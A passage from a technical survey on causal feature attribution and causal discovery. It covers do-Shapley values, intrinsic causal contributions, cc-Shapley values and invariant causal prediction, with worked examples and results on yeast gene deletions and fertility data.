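$U$ and $E$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. In both processes $Y$ equals $E$ in every record, so the data look identical. But setting $X$ to 3 raises the expected outcome to 3 in the first process, because $U$ keeps its mean of 0, and leaves it at 0 in the second. The problem also arises without exact cancellation. If $Y = aX + bU + E$, the data determine only $a + b$, so the effect of $X$ could be anything.

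A hidden cause elsewhere in the graph can be harmless. Suppose it affects two features that both cause $Y$ but don't influence each other, and it has no other route to $Y$. Adjusting for the second feature then blocks the back-door path from the first feature to $Y$. do-Shapley values therefore don't require causal sufficiency if the graph shows where the hidden causes act and every effect in the formula is identifiable.

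With $d$ features, the formula contains up to $2^d$ such effects. Parafita and colleagues checked each effect when the calculation reached it and stopped if it was not identifiable, which could happen after hours of work. Witter and colleagues prove that if the $d$ effects of single features are all identifiable, so is every joint effect. With 20 features, an analyst therefore needs 20 checks instead of up to 1,048,576. The proof shows that whenever a standard identification algorithm fails for a set of features, the pattern of hidden causes responsible also blocks identification for at least one single feature, either in the set or cut off from $Y$ by the set.

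The theorem relies only on the graph, so an effect that fails the check may still be computable under further assumptions, for example about the form of the equations. The check also depends on the graph being correct. If the analyst leaves out a hidden common cause, an effect can pass the check even though it would fail with the true graph.

The data must also satisfy *positivity*, which requires every combination of feature values to have a positive probability. If a feature $M$ always equals another feature $X$, and both might affect $Y$ directly, there are no records in which they differ, so an analyst cannot tell from the data how much of the effect is due to each. The salary example would come close to violating positivity if the analyst asked about 22-year-olds with a doctorate and 20 years' seniority.

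### Computing the values

The original approach derives a separate formula for each set of features and fits machine learning models to the terms in it. Parafita and colleagues replace this with a single fitted causal model. They take the assumed graph, give each variable a trainable function of its parents and a noise term, and train the whole model to reproduce the distribution of the data. To estimate $v(T)$, they fix the features in $T$, draw the noise terms, compute the remaining variables in causal order and average the resulting values of $Y$.

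An identifiable effect depends only on the graph and the data distribution, so any fitted model that matches both gives the same answer, even if its equations differ from the real ones. When an effect is not identifiable, the program still returns a number, but that number depends on arbitrary choices in the fitted model, so identifiability has to be checked first.

Parafita and colleagues tested the approach on an artificial process with known do-Shapley values, using 1,000 cases and repeating the experiment 30 times. The models that reproduced the data distribution best also estimated the values best. A linear model did poorly, while flexible neural models came close to the true values, including when the process had a hidden common cause. Marginal Shapley values were far from the true do-Shapley values, as expected, because they measure something different.

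Some of the formula-based estimators are *doubly robust*, meaning that they remain correct if one of two fitted parts is wrong. Estimates from a single causal model do not yet have this guarantee, and an error in one variable's equation can spread to the variables downstream.

Much of the computation is redundant. In a chain $A \to B \to Y$, setting $A$ makes no difference once $B$ is set, so $v(\{A, B\}) = v(\{B\})$. More generally, a feature can be dropped from a set if the other members block every directed path from it to the outcome. Parafita and colleagues use this to reduce each set to its smallest equivalent and store its value for reuse. In random graphs where each possible arrow had probability 0.1, the reduction removed close to 90% of the evaluations as the number of features approached 20. With an arrow probability of 0.25, it made the full calculation about ten times faster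 than evaluating every set and twice as fast as storing values without the reduction.

The gain was smaller in a run with 100 features. Fitting the model took 16 seconds. Explaining one case using 1,000 random feature orders took 26 minutes without either shortcut, 25 minutes with stored values, and 21 minutes with both stored values and the reduction. The average error was 0.00027, but both the process and the fitted model were linear, so this was an easy test of accuracy. When every feature is a direct cause of the outcome, nothing blocks any path and the reduction saves no time.

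Witter and colleagues take the redundancy further and compute the values exactly. They sort all sets of features into classes whose members have the same $v$, then add up how often each class counts in Shapley's formula. For the chain of two features, this gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12 v(\{A\}) - \tfrac12 v(\emptyset), \qquad \phi_B = v(\{B\}) - \tfrac12 v(\{A\}) - \tfrac12 v(\emptyset)$$

so three evaluations replace four. The saving grows quickly with length. A chain of 20 features has 21 classes, one for each feature that could be the last one set and one for the empty set, compared with over a million sets. At the other extreme, if all 20 features cause $Y$ directly, every set is its own class. The algorithm finds the classes by starting from the full set and removing one unblocked feature at a time, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

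The number of classes is unknown in advance, so Witter and colleagues also provide an estimator for when evaluations are limited, which uses each one on a new class. Across 156 real data sets, the number of classes was often far below $2^d$. The estimator's error fell to machine precision once it had used as many evaluations as there were classes, while two leading general-purpose estimators still had visible errors with twice as many. A search program learned the graphs from the data, and the fitted causal models served as the truth. The results therefore show that the arithmetic is accurate, but they are not evidence that the values describe the real causes in those data sets.

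### Five attributions of one case

The table collects the attributions for the running example at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$.

| Method | Target | Exposure $X_1$ | Symptom score $X_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Prediction | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | Prediction | 7/12 | 11/12 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | Prediction | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal | Prediction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 |

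The first four rows each add up to the prediction of 1.5, but the last adds up to 1, even though the predictor is the best possible one. The 0.5 gap arises because seeing a symptom score is different from setting it. A patient with an exposure of 1 has an expected score of 1, but this patient's score is 2. On average, half of the extra point comes from a disease more severe than expected from the exposure ($N_Y$) and half from noise in the score ($N_2$), so seeing the score raises the estimate of disease severity by 0.5. If someone had set the score to 2, it would carry no information about the disease, and the estimate would stay at 1.

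The 0.5 is thus the best guess at the share the noise term would get if the patient's true severity were known. It also equals the symptom score's asymmetric value, which here measures what the score reveals about unrecorded causes of the disease.

### Intrinsic causal contribution

do-Shapley values credit a variable for passing on what it received from its own causes. Take a chain $X_1 \to M \to Y$ in which $M$ copies $X_1$ exactly:

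$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad M = X_1, \qquad Y = M + N_Y$$

where both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. In a case with $x_1 = m = 1$, setting either feature, or both, raises the expected outcome to 1. Each therefore gets a do-Shapley value of 1/2, although $M$ contributes nothing of its own.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that credits a variable only with the variation it adds. The main example is a railway where train B waits for train A, and train C waits for train B. Forcing B to leave on time would reduce C's delays. But if B is only ever late because it waited for A, none of the variation in C's delay originates with B.

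To compute the measure, substitute the structural equations into one another until the outcome is a function of the noise terms alone. Then ask how much uncertainty about $Y$ disappears when a set of noise terms becomes known:

$$v(T) = -\psi(Y \mid N_T)$$

Here $\psi$ is the average remaining variance or, for discrete outcomes, the entropy. Shapley's formula averages over the orders in which the noise terms can become known. The contributions, including one for the outcome's own noise, are never negative and add up to the total uncertainty about $Y$.

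Substituting along the chain gives $Y = N_1 + N_Y$, which has variance 2. Of this variance, 1 is attributed to $X_1$, 1 to the outcome's own noise and 0 to $M$. Yet setting $M$ to any value fixes the expected outcome at that value, whatever $X_1$ is. Without $N_Y$, setting $M$ would fix the outcome completely, but $M$'s share would still be 0.

The two answers are useful for different questions. A doctor who can block the step at $M$ with a drug needs to know the effect of intervening on it, and the intrinsic contribution of 0 would wrongly suggest that the drug is useless. A railway manager looking for the source of delays needs the intrinsic contribution, because better maintenance of a train that is late only when it waits for others would not reduce the delays. Janzing and colleagues also mention the driver of a bank's money van, who could reduce the bank's revenue by stealing the money,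 but such thefts would help explain why revenue varies only if they happened often enough to matter.

do-Shapley values explain why the expected outcome in one case differs from the average, whereas intrinsic contributions explain why outcomes vary across cases. In the running example, the variance of the disease is 2. Exposure and the disease's own noise each contribute 1, and the symptom score contributes nothing.

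Noise terms are usually unobservable, but Janzing and colleagues relate a measure based on them to possible actions through *structure-preserving interventions*. After the parents of a variable have taken their values, someone draws a new noise value from the same distribution and sets the variable to the result of its equation. The railway could do this by redrawing the delay that B adds while still making B wait for A. These interventions leave the joint distribution of the observed variables unchanged, and any dependence of $Y$ on the new noise value is causal because that value was drawn at random.

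The contributions depend on which variables the analyst includes. If $X_1$ is left out of the chain, all the variation in $M$ is attributed to $M$ itself, and the contribution of $M$ rises from 0 to 1. Janzing and colleagues compare this to a document that several authors extend in turn, where a reader who has never heard of the first author credits the second with both sections. Adding exact copies of a cause between it and the outcome does not change the cause's contribution, but with do-Shapley and causal Shapley values, each added copy receives part of the cause's credit.

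More seriously, even the graph and the complete data distribution may not determine the contributions. Suppose $X$ and $N_Y$ are independent fair coins, and $Y$ is their exclusive-or in one process but equals $N_Y$ in another. In both processes, $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins, yet the intrinsic contribution of $X$ is half a bit in the first and zero in the second. Experiments that set $X$ would not distinguish the two processes either, because $Y$ remains a fair coin in both.

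Janzing and colleagues defend this with an example from encryption. If $X$ is a message and $N_Y$ a random secret key, the encrypted text $Y$ looks unrelated to the message, even though the message clearly contributed to it. The defence works well when someone could in principle obtain the key. Otherwise, the analyst has to justify the form of the equations in another way. Analysts commonly assume that the noise is added to the effect of the parents, so subtracting a variable's expected value given its parents from its observed value recovers the noise.

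### Conditioning on a common effect

do-Shapley values and intrinsic contributions give zero to anything downstream of the outcome. In the earlier example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, diabetes ($Y$) and carbohydrates ($C$) both raise the measured glucose ($G$), so the graph is $C \to G \leftarrow Y$. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, and both measures give both features zero. This is correct as an answer about causes, but it is useless to a researcher looking for signs of the disease, who would want credit for glucose and none for breakfast.

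Martin and Haufe designed *cc-Shapley values*, short for causal context, for this purpose. Ordinary Shapley values for an outcome ask how much a feature improves the estimate of $Y$ when other features are already known. If one of those is a collider such as glucose, knowing it creates an association between its causes. Martin and Haufe therefore set the other features by intervention and only observe the feature under study. With $S$ as the set of other features, the gain is

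$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and Shapley's weights average it over all sets $S$. Setting a variable removes the arrows into it, so it is no longer a collider and cannot create a spurious association. If someone fixed the glucose level by hand, the patient's breakfast would carry no information about diabetes.

The example shows how large the effect is. In it, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrates have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise in the glucose reading has a standard deviation of 10. Two patients both have a glucose reading of 133.

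| | 120 units of carbohydrate | 20 units of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | Below 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Carbohydrates, ordinary Shapley value | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Carbohydrates, cc-Shapley value | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose, both methods | −0.01 | 0.49 |

cc-Shapley values give breakfast nothing but still use it to interpret the glucose reading, which is why the same reading counts strongly towards diabetes in one patient and hardly at all in the other.

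Once cc-Shapley removes the spurious credit, its values no longer add up to the change in predicted probability. For the first patient, the two ordinary Shapley values add up to −0.15, the fall in probability from 15% to nearly zero. The cc-Shapley values add up to −0.01 and leave most of that fall unexplained. The sum property fails because the method treats the feature under study differently from the others, so no single value function covers both. Another method is better suited to explaining why a particular patient's estimated risk is low.

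Martin and Haufe also report that causal Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score in this example, and they call the result false. The score is false as a statement about diabetes but correctly describes the model's output, since a good model lowers its estimate when the patient has eaten more.

cc-Shapley values do not measure causal effects on the outcome either. In the running example at (1, 2), exposure gets 1 and the symptom score gets

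$$\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac43 - 0\bigr) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1) = \tfrac{11}{12}$$

which is the same as its conditional value. Reading glasses would likewise get some credit for strokes even if the data included age. Setting age by intervention removes the association between glasses and strokes, but the average also includes the case with no other features set, where the association remains. The method keeps associations that come from a common cause or from an effect of the outcome, and removes those that arise only from conditioning on a common effect.

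A feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if the graph contains no open path between the feature and the outcome. Under faithfulness, the method therefore has the statistical association property that Haufe and colleagues call for. The two exclusive-or coins violate faithfulness, and each has a cc-Shapley value of 1/4 when $Y = 1$. In this example, the method thus avoids the main weakness of scoring features one at a time.

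Asymmetric Shapley values would also give breakfast zero credit and glucose some credit if they were applied to the outcome instead of the prediction. But the two methods differ in a chain $Y \to M \to X$, where asymmetric Shapley values add $M$ first and leave no credit for $X$, while cc-Shapley values credit $X$. Both methods credit $X$ in the reversed chain $X \to M \to Y$.

Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 random linear processes with eight features and measured how the weight of one feature changed when they added a second. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often moved the weight far from its original value, but setting it by intervention left the weight almost unchanged. This result is close to what the definition guarantees. Having an algorithm learn each graph from the data made the test more demanding, but the processes were linear with non-Gaussian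 noise, the kind for which that algorithm works.

In a second simulation, body mass index raised the risk of type 2 diabetes, and the other two features, blood glucose and average blood sugar, depended on both diabetes and body mass index. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative score, as if it protected against the disease. The cc-Shapley value was positive and equal to the score of body mass index on its own, because setting the two blood measures affects neither body mass index nor diabetes.

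The only real data came from a study of signalling proteins in cells. Martin and Haufe used eight proteins, each at one of three concentration levels, and treated one of them, PKA, as the outcome. Considered alone, a high level of PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, whereas its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive. In the published graph, PKC connects to PKA through several colliders, so collider bias is a plausible explanation for the difference.

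This agreement with the single-feature scores is weak support for the method, since such scores miss interactions. Nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins, and the result also depends on the published graph being right. The method assumes no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, or up to 2,048 models for eight features. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations.

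## Invariant causal prediction

do-Shapley and cc-Shapley values both start from a causal graph, which someone has to supply or learn. Invariant causal prediction looks for the causes of an outcome without a graph. In exchange, it needs data from at least two environments, such as two hospitals, or an experiment and its control group.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that an intervention in a structural causal model leaves the equations of all other variables unchanged. An outcome that nobody intervenes on therefore has the same equation in every environment, and the same distribution given all its direct causes. In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, a clean-up campaign might change people's exposure, and a new questionnaire might make the symptom score noisier. Neither changes the equation $Y = X_1 + N_Y$,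 so patients with the same exposure have the same distribution of disease severity before and after. This is not true of patients with the same symptom score.

Economists have discussed this property since the 1940s under the name *autonomy*. Peters and colleagues search for sets of features given which the outcome has the same distribution in every environment, and use the property to draw conclusions about causes from those sets.

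### The assumption and the algorithm

The main version of the method is linear. It assumes that there is a set of features $S^*$, with coefficients $\gamma_j$, such that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{j \in S^*} \gamma_j X_j^e + \varepsilon^e$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the features in $S^*$ and has the same distribution in all environments. The features themselves may have any distribution, and it may differ from one environment to the next. In a linear structural causal model, the parents of $Y$ form such a set if no environment involves an intervention on $Y$ and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its parents.

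Any set $S$ for which the equation holds with some choice of coefficients is an *invariant set*. For each candidate $S$, the null hypothesis $H_{0,S}$ is that $S$ is invariant. The algorithm has two steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty set, test $H_{0,S}$ at a level $\alpha$ such as 0.05. This means that the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$.
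2. Output the features that belong to every set the test did not reject:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S:\; H_{0,S} \text{ not rejected}} S$$

If the test rejects every set, the output is empty. The method takes the intersection because several sets may be invariant, and nothing in the data shows which of them is $S^*$. A feature that appears in all of them must be in $S^*$.

The guarantee is that $\hat S$ contains only true causes with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and the proof takes two lines. If the test does not reject $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so $\hat S$ cannot contain anything outside it. Since $H_{0,S^*}$ is true, this happens with probability at least $1 - \alpha$:

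$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(H_{0,S^*} \text{ not rejected}) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha$$

With 13 features the algorithm runs 8,192 tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because a false cause can enter the output only if the algorithm wrongly rejects $S^*$. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove features from the intersection. A feature missing from the output may still be a cause, so its absence is not evidence that it has no effect.

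The analyst has to know which environment each case came from, but not what made the environments different. The method doesn't need a causal graph or a list of the variables each intervention acted on. If the analyst merges data from several interventions into one environment, the guarantee still holds, although the output may be smaller. The guarantee also doesn't depend on faithfulness, because effects that cancel can only cause extra sets to pass the invariance test.

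### Three second environments

With unlimited data, we can work out the results for the running example by hand. In the original environment, every noise variance is 1. The table compares this environment with three possible second environments: one where the variance of $N_2$ rises to 4, one where the variance of $X_1$ rises to 4, and one where both do. Each cell gives the regression coefficients, followed by the variance of the *residuals* (the differences between actual and predicted outcomes).

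| Features in $S$ | Original | $N_2$ changes | $X_1$ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none; 2 | none; 2 | none; 5 | none; 5 |
| $X_1$ | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.67; 0.67 | 0.33; 1.33 | 0.83; 0.83 | 0.56; 2.22 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.5, 0.5; 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2; 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5; 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2; 0.8 |
| Sets that pass | | $\emptyset$, $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |
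| Output | | empty | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |

If only the symptom score becomes noisier, the regressions that use it change, and both sets that contain $X_2$ fail. But the disease does not depend on the score, so its overall distribution stays the same and the empty set passes. The output is then empty, which is correct but identifies no causes. In general, intervening on an effect of the outcome can only rule out that effect as a cause.

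If only exposure becomes more variable, the variance of the disease rises from 2 to 5, so the empty set fails. The set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes even though it contains a symptom, because once exposure is known, the relation between disease and symptom score depends only on $N_Y$ and $N_2$, which have not changed. The set $\{X_1\}$ also passes, and intersecting the two sets removes the symptom. If the noise in exposure and the noise in the symptom score both change, only $\{X_1\}$ passes. *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) works through an example of this last type, where the noise in the cause and the noise in the effect both double in size.

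An environment that acts on the disease itself violates the assumption. Suppose the variance of $N_Y$ rises to 4, perhaps because a new treatment works for some patients and harms others. The residual variance for $\{X_1\}$ rises from 1 to 4, so this set fails, as do the other three. The output is empty again, so in this case the violation makes the result uninformative but not false.

Adding environments can only enlarge the ideal output, because a set has to be invariant in all of them to pass. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models, certain interventions are enough to recover all the parents of $Y$, given unlimited data. One sufficient condition is that each feature is the only target of an intervention in some environment, and that this intervention changes the feature's mean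 or variance. A single additional environment can also be enough if it rescales the noise of every feature by an independent random factor. One intervention on a single parent is almost always enough if that parent comes last in the causal order and all the other parents have arrows into it.

### Choosing the environments

An analyst can create environments without running an experiment by splitting one observational data set on some variable, provided the outcome does not influence that variable. Peters and colleagues suggest using a variable that comes before the outcome in time.

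In the running example, an analyst would violate this condition by splitting the original patients into those with symptom scores above zero and those with scores below. Among patients with the same exposure, those with high scores tend to be more severely ill, so $\{X_1\}$ fails, and so does the empty set. But a patient's exact score already determines which group the patient is in, so $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ both pass. The method therefore identifies the symptom as a cause of the disease, and more data would only make this error more certain.

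The same split is legitimate and the same output is correct in the reversed process described earlier, $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$, which produces identical data. The method can do without a causal graph only because the analyst already knows one causal fact, that the outcome did not influence the division into environments. This assumption is usually much easier to defend than a full graph, since, for example, a patient's disease in 2020 cannot have determined which hospital collected data in 2010.

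### Two tests for invariance

The algorithm works with any valid test of $H_{0,S}$. Peters and colleagues propose two, both of which check only whether the regression coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment. This is slightly weaker than requiring the whole noise distribution to match.

Method I takes each environment in turn, fits a linear regression on the data from all the others and uses it to predict the $m$ outcomes it left out. It then compares the prediction errors with the size they should have if nothing had changed. With $r$ for the vector of errors, it computes

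$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\; r^\top (s^2 C)^{-1} r$$

where $s^2$ is the residual variance in the other environments and the matrix $C$ allows for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If $S$ is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, $Q$ follows an F distribution. Its degrees of freedom are $m$ and $k - |S| - 1$, where $k$ is the number of cases in the other environments. A value of $Q$ that is too large for this distribution suggests that the relation has changed. The method rejects $S$ if the p-value falls below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments in any of these comparisons. This is the Chow test, which economists have used since 1960 to check whether two regressions are the same.

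Method II is faster. It fits one regression to all the data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. It is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to yes-or-no outcomes.

Both tests compare only coefficients and variances, so they can miss some changes. If the distribution of exposure had a different shape in the second environment but the same mean and variance, the mean and variance of the disease would also stay the same. The empty set would then pass, and the output would be empty even though the distribution of the disease had changed.

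The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 40 features have about a trillion. The search can stop early if the empty set is accepted or if two accepted sets share no features, because the output is then certain to be empty. Otherwise, an analyst can limit the size of the sets or first select a few promising features with an ordinary regression method. If this selection keeps all the true causes with probability $1 - \alpha$, the guarantee falls from $1 - \alpha$ to $1 - 2\alpha$.

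### From sets to effect sizes

The method also gives a confidence interval for each feature's coefficient. For every accepted set, the analyst computes ordinary confidence intervals from the pooled data and assigns a coefficient of zero to the features outside the set. The final interval for a feature contains every value that any accepted set allows. The true coefficients all lie in these intervals with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, because the test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$ and the ordinary intervals for $S^*$ miss a true coefficient with probability at most $\alpha$.

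In the running example with unlimited data, these intervals shrink to a few possible values. If only $N_2$ changes, the coefficient of exposure is either 0 or 1. If only $X_1$ changes, it is either 0.5 or 1, which shows that exposure is a cause but leaves two candidates for the size of its effect. If both change, only the value 1 remains.

Invariant causal prediction produces a data-level explanation consisting of one list of causes for the whole population, a bound on the probability that the list contains an error, and intervals for the linear effects. Unlike the attributions in the previous sections, it gives no numbers for individual patients and does not divide a prediction into shares. There is no trained model to explain, because the regressions serve only as tests. The method covers only direct causes. If emissions affected the disease only through the recorded exposure, the true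 set $S^*$ would exclude emissions, whereas do-Shapley values would give them credit.

Peters and colleagues illustrate this with data on 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The outcome was whether a pupil later obtained a bachelor's degree, and the 13 features included test score, race and family income. The team split the pupils into two environments at the median distance from the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of features. Only two of the 90% intervals excluded zero. A higher test score had a positive effect, and having a father without a college degree had a negative one. The interval for a feature includes zero if any accepted set omits that feature, so both of these features must have been in all 1,565 sets.

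The analysis assumes that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree. This seems doubtful, since a pupil who lives near a college can save money by living at home. The team presents the study as an example of how to use the method and does not claim to know the right answer.

### Simulations

To test the guarantee, Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets from random linear Gaussian models in each of 100 scenarios. The graphs had 5 to 40 variables, and each data set combined 100 to 500 observational cases with 100 to 500 cases from an environment with interventions. They compared invariant causal prediction with two kinds of regression and several algorithms that estimate the whole causal graph.

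At a confidence level of 95%, invariant causal prediction selected a false cause in at most about 5% of the data sets in every scenario, and often in fewer. This held even when the interventions could include the outcome, which violates the method's assumption. Every other method's error rate reached 40% or more. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because none of the other methods guarantees control of this error, and the regressions aren't designed to find causes.

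Invariant causal prediction did less well at finding exactly the right set of causes. It was the best method in 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM was the best in 54. Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that LiNGAM can identify an entire graph from observational data if the relations are linear and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian. The noise in these simulations was Gaussian within each environment, but pooling two environments with different variances gives a non-Gaussian mixture, and LiNGAM apparently benefited from this. No theorem covers this use, because the pooled noise terms are not independent of one another.

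An analyst who wants the best single guess at the causes would therefore often do better with another method. Invariant causal prediction is more useful when a false claim is costly, for example when each proposed cause leads to an expensive experiment.

### Gene deletions in yeast

The main test on real data used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 deletion strains, each missing one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They tried to predict which deletions would affect which other genes, and could check their predictions because the deletions had been carried out.

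To keep the check fair, they divided the deletions into three blocks. When testing a gene as a possible cause, they left out the block containing its deletion. They also left out any deletion of the target gene, because that would intervene on the outcome. For each target they preselected ten candidate causes, tested sets of up to three, and kept only results with a single cause. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the gene moved the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its values in ordinary yeast. By this criterion, 9.2% of random guesses would be correct.

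Method II found eight pairs that were significant and could be checked, and six of them were correct. The table shows how many of each method's top eight pairs were correct.

| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Invariant prediction, Method I | 6 |
| Invariant prediction, Method II | 6 |
| Search for the best-fitting graph, using the deletions (GIES) | 2 |
| Bounds on effects from an estimated graph (IDA) | 2 |
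| Correlation in ordinary yeast | 1 |
| Correlation in all the data | 2 |

Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The result depended somewhat on the settings. With a different method of preselection, five out of eight predictions were right. With a looser requirement for how well the model had to fit, Method II made 21 predictions and got nine right.

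The experiment also shows how the guarantee can fail on real data. Peters and colleagues set the significance level to keep the probability of even one false pair at or below 1% if the model was correct, but two of the eight pairs turned out to be wrong. They list possible reasons, including nonlinear relations, hidden variables and side effects of the deletions. The criterion could also have misclassified a true effect, since each deletion was measured only once. The stated 1% is therefore not a reliable guide to the real error rate.

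The method also found very few effects. The 1,479 deletions and 6,170 genes form about 9.1 million pairs, and 9.2% of these gives roughly 840,000 effects. Many of those are indirect, and some are probably noise, but six correct predictions are still a tiny fraction. In this setting, the method is useful for picking a few promising experiments.

Meinshausen and colleagues returned to the yeast data with a stricter criterion, because when a different method was validated on gene deletions earlier, the results depended heavily on what counted as a correct prediction. They require a *strong intervention effect*, which means that the deleted gene's activity and the target's activity must each fall outside the range of all their values in the rest of the data, leaving aside experiments on the gene in question. This excludes borderline cases, although a pair that fails the criterion may still be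 causal. They conclude that the method can help decide which deletions to try next.

### Nonlinear relations

If the true relation is nonlinear, the linear tests can reject the true causes and accept a wrong set. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example with the same features as the running example but different equations:

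$$Y = X_1 + 0.5X_1^2 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = 0.5X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + N_2$$

The two noise terms have equal variance, and the environments shift the mean of $X_1$. A linear regression on $X_1$ cannot capture the squared term, so its fit changes between environments and $\{X_1\}$ fails. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + N_Y + N_2$. The symptom score can therefore stand in for the squared term:

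$$Y - X_1 - 0.5X_2 = 0.5N_Y - 0.5N_2$$

The right-hand side has the same distribution in every environment and, with Gaussian noise, is independent of both features. Only the set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes the test, so the method wrongly identifies the symptom as a cause. This should be rare, because the coefficients have to match exactly. But it shows that the guarantee depends on using a test that is right for the data, since a test that wrongly rejects $S^*$ can lead to a false claim.

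The nonlinear version states the null hypothesis without any equation. With $E$ denoting the environment, $H_{0,S}$ says that $Y$ is independent of $E$ once the features in $S$ are known:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S$$

The environment can now be a continuous quantity, such as latitude. Testing this hypothesis is much harder. No test can control its error rate for every distribution and still have any power, so each test has to assume that the relations are simple in some way.

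Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests. One fits a flexible model to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. Another predicts the environment from the features in $S$, first without the outcome and then with it. If $S$ is invariant, knowing the outcome should not improve this prediction. The residual test was the most robust across their simulations. All six tests had trouble finding the causes when the outcome had more than two.

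Their main example is the fertility rate, the average number of children per woman. The data come from the United Nations, the environments are six continents, and there are nine candidate causes, including infant mortality, income and education. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the test accepted three sets:

- mortality under the age of five
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per person

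The output is empty because no feature is in all three accepted sets. Infant mortality and mortality under five are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. To keep some information in such cases, Heinze-Deml and colleagues introduce *defining sets*, which are minimal sets that share at least one feature with every accepted set. Infant mortality and mortality under five form one such set. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is a direct cause of fertility with probability at least 90%, although the data can't show which.

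The six other defining sets are harder to use because each contains three features. One, for example, consists of under-five mortality, income and imports.

The accepted sets also give bounds on the effect of an intervention. For most African countries in 2013, all the accepted models predict that fertility would be lower if both child mortality rates fell to the European average. The exceptions are mainly countries whose rates were already close to that level.

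To check the intervals, the team left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility changed in its countries between 1973 and 2008. The table shows how often the intervals contained the actual change.

| Stated coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear invariant prediction | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest with all nine features | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
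| Average change on other continents | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The invariant models met their stated coverage at every level, whereas the random forest was overconfident. Part of the difference arises because an interval that must include several models' predictions is wider than one from a single model. The check also tests predictions of observed outcomes, so it is only indirect evidence that child mortality affects fertility.

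The causal interpretation requires that the continent affect fertility only through the nine features. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call their choices debatable and note that the data do not include the spread of new ideas, such as changing attitudes to family size, which according to one theory is the main reason for falling fertility.

### Data without labelled environments

In economic records, conditions change over time, but nobody labels the periods. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, adapt the method to data with a time order. A set $S$ is now invariant if one linear equation holds at every time $t$,

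$$Y_t = \mu + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j X_{t,j} + \varepsilon_t$$

with the same coefficients throughout and independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. The rest of the algorithm is the same. In the running example, the variance of exposure might drift slowly from 1 to 4 over twenty years. The disease would become more variable, so the empty set would fail, but the regression on exposure would keep its coefficient of 1 and its residual variance of 1.

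Pfister and colleagues' tests compare the residuals across many stretches of time and use simulated noise to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. They warn that the alternative, finding the change points first and treating the periods between them as environments, can invalidate the guarantee or reduce power because it estimates the environments from the same data. They also show that the Chow test is slow to detect changes in coefficients as the sample grows, and they recommend testing coefficients and variances separately.

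The sequential version can find effects that occur within a single time step. *Granger causality*, the usual tool for time series, tests whether one variable's past helps to predict another, so it depends on a delay between cause and effect. If a central bank's decision moved the exchange rate within the same month, monthly data would show no delay. Invariance can still identify the cause, as long as the behaviour of the causes changes over time. If it never changes, the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the method identifies no causes. Pfister and colleagues apply the method to monetary policy, where such effects are plausible.

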